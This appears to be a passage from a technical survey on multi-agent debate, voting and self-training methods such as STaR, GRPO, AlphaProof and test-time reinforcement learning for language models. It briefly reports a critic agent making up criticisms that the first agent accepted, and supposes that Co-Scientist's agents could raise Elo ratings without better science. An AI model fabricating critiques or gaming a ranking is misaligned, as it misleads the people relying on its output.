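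Qian found that models changed their answers much less often on questions with no correct answer. Committees of two or three recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 political and social questions. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly changed how much agreement the models expressed, but at least 92% of their final choices matched their initial ones. A transcript full of disagreement is therefore poor evidence that the models are reconsidering their answers. Qian did not measure whether the discussions produced better answers.

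### When debate should have an advantage

Debate may be more useful on questions where voting helps little. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a debate between two agents with a moderator, each limited to 960 generated tokens per question. On questions that require combining several facts, Llama scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with the vote, but Ministral scored higher with the vote. Llama's gain is uncertain, because debate used much more of its token allowance than the vote did. On school mathematics, debate lowered Llama's score from 83.3% to 60.7%.

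Debate produced a net gain over the vote only when all three votes differed. In the 74 cases where this happened for Llama, debate fixed 16 answers and spoiled two. In the 127 cases where all three votes agreed, it fixed 17 and spoiled 18. A system could vote first and hold a debate only after a three-way split, but this rule beat the better of the two methods by only 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, differences that could be due to chance. The rule also skips debate on most of the questions where debate helps. At least two votes had agreed in 31 of the 47 cases that debate fixed for Llama.

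Another possibility is that copies of one model are too similar to improve each other's answers. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. This is good evidence that agents with different weaknesses can correct each other. But across 80 mixed teams of three, debate scored 88.4% on average, compared with 89.4% for a vote over nine samples from the same models.

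The two results are compatible because the 63.7% figure leaves out debates that overturned a correct majority and starts from only three answers. Six more independent samples would often correct a wrong two-to-one majority without any discussion. Mixing models clearly helped some weak teams, but a vote over the mixture helped them more. Only one type of mixed team clearly beat its matched vote on any test, by 2.8 points on academic questions, which is weak evidence given the number of comparisons.

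Giving copies of one model different personalities did not help either. Debates between three nearly identical personas scored 4.2 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary debates on the three tests where the models had room to improve. More varied personas recovered part of the loss.

### Finding errors in tables

Parmar and colleagues report the strongest result for a debate-like method. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet 100 real tables with planted errors and asked it to list the wrong cells. In the debate version, a critic agent checked each proposed error against the table and the first agent then revised its list, for up to three rounds. The two agents had different roles, whereas the agents in Du's design have equal ones.

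*Precision* is the share of flagged cells that really are wrong, *recall* is the share of wrong cells that the system flags, and F1 combines them into a score from 0 to 1:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.279 | 0.172 | 0.191 | 4,539 |
| Vote over five samples | 0.268 | 0.158 | 0.176 | 12,519 |
| Debate | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.465 | 28,558 |

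Voting failed because the samples missed the same errors. If only one sample in five flags a wrong cell, a majority vote discards that finding. Debate used more than twice as many tokens as the vote, so the two were not compared at equal compute. But going from three samples to five did not improve the vote, and there is little reason to expect that ten would. Parmar and colleagues credit the critic with removing false alarms. That explains the higher precision but not the higher recall, so the revisions must also have found errors that the first attempt missed.

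The gain was smaller for other models, about 0.08 for Qwen3 and 0.07 for DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to gain 0.31, but most of its single-agent answers were in a format the scoring program could not read. With clearer formatting instructions, its gain fell to 0.014.

The same kind of debate did not help models write a sequence of cleaning operations for a table. Parmar and colleagues measured the share of operations that referred to existing columns. Debate lowered this share by 1.6 points for Claude and by 12.7 to 15.5 points for the other three models. For Claude, the share of cells that ended up correct hardly changed. When the researchers looked more closely at Claude's debates, they found that the first agent had accepted 95.3% of the criticisms, including many that the critic had made up.

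Parmar and colleagues give a condition for when debate helps. Let a be the share of items that are right at first, c the probability that the critic judges an item correctly, and r the probability that the first agent can fix an error once the critic has found it. Debate helps if

(1 − a)·c·r > a·(1 − c)

The left side is the share of items debate fixes, and the right side is the share it spoils. This is the previous section's rule for self-critique, with the rate of fixing split into the rate of finding errors and the rate of repairing those found. Suppose the critic is right 80% of the time. If 20 of 100 items are right at first and every error the critic finds gets repaired, debate fixes 64 items and spoils four. If 87 are right at first and only a fifth of the errors the critic finds get repaired, debate fixes about two and spoils about 17.

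The condition matched the direction of the results on all nine types of task in the study, but this is limited support because Parmar and colleagues rated the critic's accuracy only as "high" or "low" and estimated r roughly. Their experiment on repairing table cells is a better test. The agent had to propose correct values, which is also a writing task, but the critic could check each value against the rest of the table. Debate raised F1 from 0.206 to 0.467.

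In arithmetic, a vote already removes most mistakes because independent attempts tend to make different ones. When looking for errors in tables, independent attempts missed the same errors, but a critic could look up each disputed cell. A critic with evidence can move the first agent towards right answers more often than towards wrong ones, and the martingale model leaves out this bias.

Parmar and colleagues tested the role of evidence by letting the critic run code on the tables in the task of writing cleaning operations. These are Claude's scores, again for the share of operations that referred to real columns:

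| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 81.4% |
| One agent that checks itself by running code | 80.1% |
| Critic without code | 74.3% |
| Critic with code | 81.7% |
| Critic with code, and only criticisms that cite data count | 86.7% |

Code alone did not help a single agent, and adding a critic alone made results worse. The best version combined a separate critic with code and a rule that the first agent should ignore criticisms without evidence. However, no version gave that rule to a single agent that checks itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depended on having two agents.

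### Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist uses debate to choose between research ideas, which nobody can check against an answer key. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Towards an AI co-scientist*. Their paper on the system, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and several agents, all based on Google's Gemini models, work on it. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes their roles:

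- The generation agent proposes hypotheses based on the scientific literature, and the proximity agent groups similar ones so that the search stays varied.
- The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
- The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates between scientists, and updates their ratings.
- The evolution agent improves and combines the top-ranked hypotheses, and the results enter the tournament as new candidates.
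- The meta-review agent looks for patterns in the debates, passes them on as feedback, and writes the final proposal.

A supervisor agent plans the work and decides which agents run. The scientist can add ideas or criticisms at any time.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, which is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. In its standard form, a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. Each comparison transfers points from the loser to the winner, and an unexpected win transfers more than an expected one.

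Gottweis and colleagues report that hypothesis quality kept improving as the system used more computation in automated tests on 15 expert-chosen research goals. A rising Elo score shows that the ranking agent tends to judge newer hypotheses better than older ones. If that agent tends to rank detailed, confident proposals higher, the evolution agent can raise the score by writing more of them without improving the science. The top rating can also rise because a good early hypothesis keeps gaining points by beating weak newer ones. In OpenDeepThink, the programming system that also ranks candidates in pairs, repeated selection lowered accuracy on expert questions outside programming.

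Gottweis and colleagues report three cases in which laboratory results, rather than Gemini's opinion, supported the system's proposals. Some existing drugs it proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory at doses doctors could realistically use. Acting on drug targets it proposed for liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, reduced scarring in small lab-grown models of human liver tissue. Asked how certain pieces of mobile DNA spread between species of bacteria, it proposed that they interact with the tails of many different viruses, which matched a result the researchers had already confirmed but not yet published.

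These are good reasons to think the system can produce useful hypotheses. But cell and tissue experiments are an early stage of drug development, and many compounds that work there later fail in patients. Gottweis and colleagues also used clinicians' feedback and computational analysis, along with the system's own ranking, to select the leukaemia drugs. The bacterial result shows the system could reach a correct explanation, but the researchers chose a question they already knew had an interesting answer.

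Neither the ratings nor the laboratory results isolate the effect of debate. Gemini might have proposed the same drugs in a single long answer, or the literature search might account for the results. According to Google DeepMind, the system spends most of its computation verifying hypotheses, including by checking them against papers and databases. This is closer to the evidence-based criticism that worked in data cleaning than to an exchange of opinions. A more direct test would give Gemini the same tools and computation without the tournament, then have a laboratory test hypotheses from both systems without knowing which system produced them. Including some low-ranked hypotheses would show whether the ranking predicts experimental success. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)*, Google has published pseudocode and prompts but not the code, so outside researchers would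 have to rebuild the system to try this.

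## Training on candidates that pass an external check

Voting, judging and debate can produce a better answer, but they leave the model no better at the next question. To make the improvement last, engineers fine-tune the model on the candidates the system selected. The safest way to select them is with an external check, such as an answer key or a proof checker.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

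In *expert iteration*, a slow search finds better actions than the model would choose on its own, and the model then learns to imitate the search. Thomas Anthony and colleagues introduced the term in 2017. That year, DeepMind used much the same idea in AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, and soon extended it to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

AlphaZero's network reads a position and outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. During training, the program runs 800 simulated continuations before each move and uses most of them on moves that have looked good so far. If the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search keeps reaching good positions through it and runs 60% of its simulations there, training pushes the network's probability for that move towards 60%. Training also pushes the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual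 result of the game. The next search uses the improved network, so it runs fewer simulations on bad moves and produces a better target for training.

The loop works only while the search plays better than the network alone. The finished AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. During training, AlphaGo Zero replaced its current network only if a new one won more than 55% of 400 games against it. Samuel's program used a similar test, in which Alpha had to win a majority of games against Beta. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated one network continuously.

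### Language models that learn from their correct answers

The simplest version for language models replaces the search with repeated sampling. In STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning for each training question, and the system keeps the reasoning if the final answer matches the answer key. It then fine-tunes the original model on everything it kept and repeats the process with the new model. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the correct answer as a hint, has it generate reasoning that leads to that answer, and leaves the hint out of the training example.

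GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, reached 72.5% on a common-sense test this way, compared with 60.0% when Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer without reasoning. Each question has five options, so bad reasoning has a fair chance of ending in the right answer and entering the training data.

ReST-EM, from Avi Singh and colleagues in 2023, scaled the method up with Google's PaLM 2 models. It sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and kept at most ten correct ones, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. Mathematics scores improved over several rounds. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and later rounds made results worse.

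### Filtering as a policy gradient

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists STaR among the forerunners of reinforcement learning for reasoning, not all of which were reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Mathematically, though, the two are very close. Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y to a question, and let r(y) be 1 if y is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is then the model's chance of being right:

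J = sum over all answers of π(y)·r(y)

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. Because ∇π(y) equals π(y)·∇log π(y), it can be written as

∇J = average over sampled answers of r(y)·∇log π(y)

Fine-tuning on an answer y moves the weights along ∇log π(y), the direction that makes y more likely, where π(y) is the probability the model gives to y. *Policy gradient*, a basic method of reinforcement learning, moves the weights along the average of r∇log π(y) over sampled answers, where r is the reward. If r is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, wrong answers add nothing to the average. One step of fine-tuning on correct answers newly sampled from the current model is therefore a policy gradient step with this reward.

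The match is exact only for the first step, because STaR and ReST-EM take many steps before they sample again. If a model learned to reproduce the filtered answers perfectly, its new probability for each correct answer would be

new π(y) = π(y)/p

where p is its old chance of being right. A model with p = 0.25 would become four times as likely to give each correct answer. However, an answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero. Filtering can't teach the model a solution to a problem it never solves, unless something it learns from other problems carries over.

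### GRPO

With rewards of 0 and 1, the plain policy gradient ignores wrong answers. It also gives a correct answer to an easy problem as much weight as a correct answer to a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. The model samples a group of answers, the external check gives each one a reward r_i, and the system computes an *advantage*:

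A_i = (r_i − mean)/std

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the other six less likely. If seven of the eight were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of +0.38, and the wrong one would have −2.65.

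GRPO applies these advantages token by token. Let ρ be a token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρ·A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i)

where "clip" restricts ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct answer by more than 20% brings no further benefit, nor does lowering a token in a wrong answer by more than 20%. This stops one batch of answers from changing the model too much. The original version also has a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which many later versions omit.

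*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. An unnecessary step in a correct solution therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this happens to a group of eight with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is less than 1% when p is 0.5 but 92% when p is 0.01. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to learning new kinds of reasoning, because the problems that most require them provide no successful attempts to learn from.

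### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's loop to mathematics. Its network proposes steps in a proof, a search explores combinations of them, and the proof checker Lean verifies the result. The network then trains on the proofs Lean accepts. To get enough practice problems, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean's formal language. Mistranslations did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

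At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would not have counted. Some solutions took up to three days, far longer than the contestants were given.

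For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of each one and continued training on them during the contest. This can help when every attempt at the original problem fails, because some variants are easier and the network can apply what it learns from solving them to the original.

### Does training add ability?

Reinforcement learning with an external check is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). It clearly raises the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

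Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether training had given models new reasoning abilities by giving trained models and their base models many attempts at each problem. They reasoned that if a base model solves a problem even once in several hundred attempts, training did not create the ability to solve it. They tested mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

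They also trained a 7-billion model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several stages. The figures are percentages of problems solved at least once:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
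| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The loss at 150 steps is small and depends on the algorithm. At that stage, models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly above the base model on new problems with 256 attempts. The loss became clear later in training, and by step 450, at 128 problems per step, the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times.

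Individual problems show the same pattern. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a run of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed four that the starting model had solved.

AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started from random play and surpassed every human player. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible actions than a Go player, so one that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. Starting from a trained base model solves that problem but keeps most attempts close to what the base model already does. AlphaZero also learns by imitating its search, whereas GRPO learns from the model's own unaided attempts. Fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's solutions (*distillation*)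 did raise its results at every number of attempts.

### Lucky guesses, longer training and combined skills

Some critics say Yue's measure is too generous to base models. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and concludes that training does encourage correct reasoning.

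Lucky guesses probably inflate some results, but they can't explain all of them. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's rare correct answers to school-level problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a wrong program has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests.

Others argue that most training runs are too short. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the 2025 project ProRL found that prolonged training enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. This contrasts with the decline over 450 steps in Yue's experiment, although ProRL trained on a much larger and more varied set of problems.

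*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a third argument, that training makes a model better at small tasks it can already do, and that the model can then chain them into solutions it could not produce before. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem about 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the whole solution. Whether training has added a new ability or made an existing one more likely to succeed is then largely a matter of definition.

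Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked directly for new solutions by taking problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 256 attempts and retesting them throughout training. Some became solvable, mostly early on, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall despite real gains. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model can easily fail 256 times in a row on a problem that it solves very rarely. In a more convincing second experiment, they trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, and its results at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks.

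### Where the gains come from

A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the dispute unresolved. It suggests that training mostly improves selection on problems the base model already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its abilities. Later measurements fit this view, though they showed very little new behaviour.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models their developers had started from, and divided the gains into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from completing more answers before the token limit. *Reliability* is the gain from completed answers being right more often. *Reach* is the gain from problems that the starting model completed eight times and got wrong every time, minus the equivalent losses. On physics problems, under the token limits from each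 model's training, finishing added 1.7 points on average, reliability 2.6 and reach only 0.3. Reach did not exceed 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, closer inspection confirmed a real difference from the starting models on just five. In one batch of 121, the starting models solved 87 when Yang gave them 56 more attempts.

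This doesn't rule out larger gains elsewhere. Yang's starting models had already learned long reasoning from other models, so they may have had less left to learn. The definition of reach is also strict, because it excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. If those counted as unsolved, reach for the second version of ProRL would be 6.7 points. The largest model in the study had 32 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems probably have.

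Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that most of the gain depends on a small number of choices. They ran a 4-billion Qwen base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the solution, except where the two models preferred different next tokens. There, the system used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of tokens:

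| Method | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices at disagreements | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The trained model's advantage vanished at 256 attempts, as in Yue's experiments. But the base model solved more problems with a few of the trained model's choices added to its output than the trained model did alone, so the trained model had learned something useful that its own results at 256 attempts did not show. The mixture's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and the mixture requires running both models for every token.

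Some useful choices were surprisingly trivial. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered about a third of the gain. But a rule that inserted "Wait" after formulas, to imitate the trained model's habit of pausing to check, cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when to pause, which a fixed rule could not reproduce.

Studies of the models' internal activity reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a significant link by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model outputs but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. Both could be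 true, since a model may learn new reasoning behaviour without changing how it represents errors.

On balance, the evidence indicates that this training can sometimes extend what a model can solve. It also suggests that, in models of up to 32 billion weights, most of the measured gain comes from using existing abilities more reliably. Outside researchers can't easily run the same comparison on the largest commercial models, because they rarely have access to the base versions.

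### Loss of variety

Repeated selection can make a model's answers more alike even when several answers are correct. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 20% of the time and another 5% of the time, and has a separate adjustable score for each answer. A policy-gradient step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its probability times the model's failure rate, here 75%. With a step size of 1, the scores rise by 0.15 and 0.0375, and the first solution goes from 4 times as likely as the second to about 4.5 times as likely. The next batch of samples then contains more of the first solution relative to the second, and the gap widens again.

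Chance makes this worse. The rarer solution is absent from 66% of groups of eight samples, and it gets no credit in those groups. A model that perfectly imitated a very large filtered batch would keep the 4-to-1 ratio, but a model that takes a small training step and then samples again is never trained toward that ratio.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 16 answers from the base model had 15.6 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. Counting openings therefore overstates how much training narrowed the model's answers, at least on these problems.

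Raising the temperature doesn't undo the damage. Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's. This slightly improved the trained model's results at large numbers of attempts, but the base model still did better.

Stopping training earlier helps more. Chen and colleagues trained their model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the share of problems solved in one attempt on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the later training went to problems the model already solved almost every time. Over the whole run, the share of training problems with at least seven of eight answers correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

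### Rewarding the best of k

Standard training maximises the average success rate p. An alternative is to maximise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A small increase in p then has a value of

k·(1 − p)^(k−1)

instead of always having a value of 1. With k = 8, an increase is worth 7.5 when p is 0.01 and only 0.06 when p is 0.5, so training concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves.

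The same principle applies to individual answers. Suppose the system draws four of a group's eight answers at random and rewards all four if any is correct. A correct answer among the four affects the result only if the other three are wrong. The probability of this is 100% if the group has one correct answer, 57% if it has two, 11% if it has four, and zero if it has six. Several methods from 2025, including one by Walder and Karkhanis, adjust training to reflect pass@k in this way.

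The formula gives the greatest value to problems with p = 0, even though these offer no correct answer to reinforce. Chen and colleagues cite Yu's 2025 argument that pass@k is better as a diagnostic for a lack of exploration than as a training objective.

Their own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, is meant to use those problems anyway. It counts how many of eight answers are correct, estimates the range of success rates that could explain the result, and averages the formula's value over that range. With k = 16, the setting in their main experiments, a problem gets a weight of 6.0 if no answers are correct, 2.1 if one is, 0.66 if two are and 0.19 if three are. Problems with four or more correct answers are not used. Unlike GRPO, the method still updates the model when every answer is wrong, by making those answers less likely. This makes other answers more likely, though they aren't guaranteed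 to be better.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary policy gradient. These are the percentages of problems solved within 256 attempts:

| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary policy gradient | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The method mostly prevented a loss and produced a clear rise only on AIME, where ten percentage points amount to three problems. It also gave less weight to correct answers than to wrong ones, a separate technique for preserving variety, so the results are not due to the weighting of problems alone. With a single attempt, it solved 75.6% of MATH-500 and 37.1% of OlympiadBench, compared with 77.5% and 39.6% for GRPO. This makes it a poor choice for a system that can submit only one answer and can't check it,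 but it may be worthwhile for one that can test hundreds of programs or proofs.

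## Training on labels and problems the model makes itself

Every method in the last section needed an answer key or a program that could check the work. Many questions have neither, so researchers also train models on the models' own verdicts. This often raises their scores, which is puzzling because no new information enters the system.

### Sharpening

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that a model can't create information about the right answers by processing its own outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that self-training reduces the computation needed to use information the model already has. A model can quickly compute how likely it is to write a given response, but finding its most likely response may take an impractical amount of search.

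Suppose a model starts its response with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete response has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation follows 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 36%. A system that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and gets a 6% response. A system that samples ten complete responses and picks the most probable one gets the 36% response about 99% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on that response makes it likely to write it on the first attempt.

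Huang and colleagues call this *sharpening*. It moves probability towards responses to which the model already gives a high *self-reward*. The self-reward can be the response's log-probability, a mark from the same model acting as a judge, or the share of samples with the same final answer. Their theory uses the log-probability. Let y*(x) be the response to prompt x that the original model rates highest. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts,

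new probability of y*(x) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model gives its top-rated response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. The definition does not require that response to be correct, so sharpening raises accuracy only if the responses a model rates highly also tend to be correct.

Huang and colleagues analyse two algorithms. *SFT-Sharpening* (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) samples N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tunes the model on it. *RLHF-Sharpening* uses reinforcement learning to maximise

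average self-reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets how strongly to penalise it. If the self-reward is the log-probability, the ideal solution raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1 it squares them, so three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% move to 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. A smaller β sharpens more.

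The original model also has to produce its top-rated response often enough for the algorithm to find it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1/π(y*(x))

where π is the original model's probability. If the top-rated response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, C is 100. (Pass@k coverage is about correct answers, whereas C is about the model's favourite ones.) They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to C. SFT-Sharpening comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning can avoid it by deliberately exploring responses that ordinary sampling rarely produces, but the proof assumes a clear gap between the best response and the runner-up, as well as a simply structured model. Their worked example is a linear model,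 which is a long way from a language model.

In their experiments, picking the most probable of 50 responses beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Fine-tuning on the selected responses raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on MATH, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school mathematics, relative to always picking the most likely token. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each training run, so they probably overstate the gains slightly. Sampling more responses sometimes made the results worse. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so the selection could favour short responses that skipped the reasoning.

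### Test-time reinforcement learning

*Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) uses agreement as the self-reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a model on the questions of a test without showing it the answers:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
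4. GRPO, the algorithm from the previous section, updates the weights using 32 of the answers.
5. The updated model answers the question again on the next pass, and the vote produces a new label.

These are the accuracies with one attempt before and after training, in percent. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
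| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the true answers to MATH-500 produced almost the same learning curve as training it on its own labels. A model trained on one mathematics test also improved on the others, so it had done more than settle on answers to particular questions.

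Some of the gain from TTRL probably has little to do with better reasoning. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL on those problems, the average fell to 624 tokens and accuracy rose by 45.4 points to 71.2%. The gain on the hardest problems was only 16.8 points. Since the model initially did worse on the easiest problems than on medium ones, something other than difficulty was presumably causing it to fail, such as rambling until it ran out of tokens. An unfinished answer matches no label, so TTRL would teach the model to finish.

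### Wrong labels and correct rewards

On AIME 2024, the first votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right label for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call the explanation a "lucky hit". Suppose that 5 of 32 answers share the same wrong result, 2 are right, and the other 25 are all different and wrong. The vote picks the shared wrong result as the label, so the 5 answers that match it are wrongly rewarded and the 2 right answers wrongly get 0. The other 25 answers correctly get 0, so reward accuracy is 78%.

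When the label is wrong, reward accuracy on that problem is

1 − (share of answers matching the label) − (share of right answers)

so it is high when a weak model's mistakes are scattered. In the AIME run, the most frequent answer initially accounted for only 16.6% of the model's answers.

This makes reward accuracy a misleading measure of how useful the training is. In the example, GRPO gives an advantage of +2.32 to each of the five answers that match the wrong label and −0.43 to every other answer, including the two right ones. Although 25 of the zero rewards are correct, they don't favour the right answer over the other discouraged ones. Any improvement has to come from the problems with right labels, or from habits that carry over between problems.

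*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked the rewards during a TTRL run on MATH-500. Reward accuracy fell from 94.7% to 94.2% over the run. By the end, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers, which make those answers more common. Scattered mistakes are also a weaker safeguard in some models. For Qwen3-1.7B, reward accuracy was 74.8% on AMC and only 61.4% on AIME 2024.

### When the majority is wrong

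Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and various other answers 20% of the time. If each round of training doubles the weight of the majority answer, the shares change as follows:

| Round | Wrong majority | Right answer | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

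After ten rounds, fewer than 4% of batches of 64 answers contain the right one, so even a perfect checker would rarely have a right answer to select.

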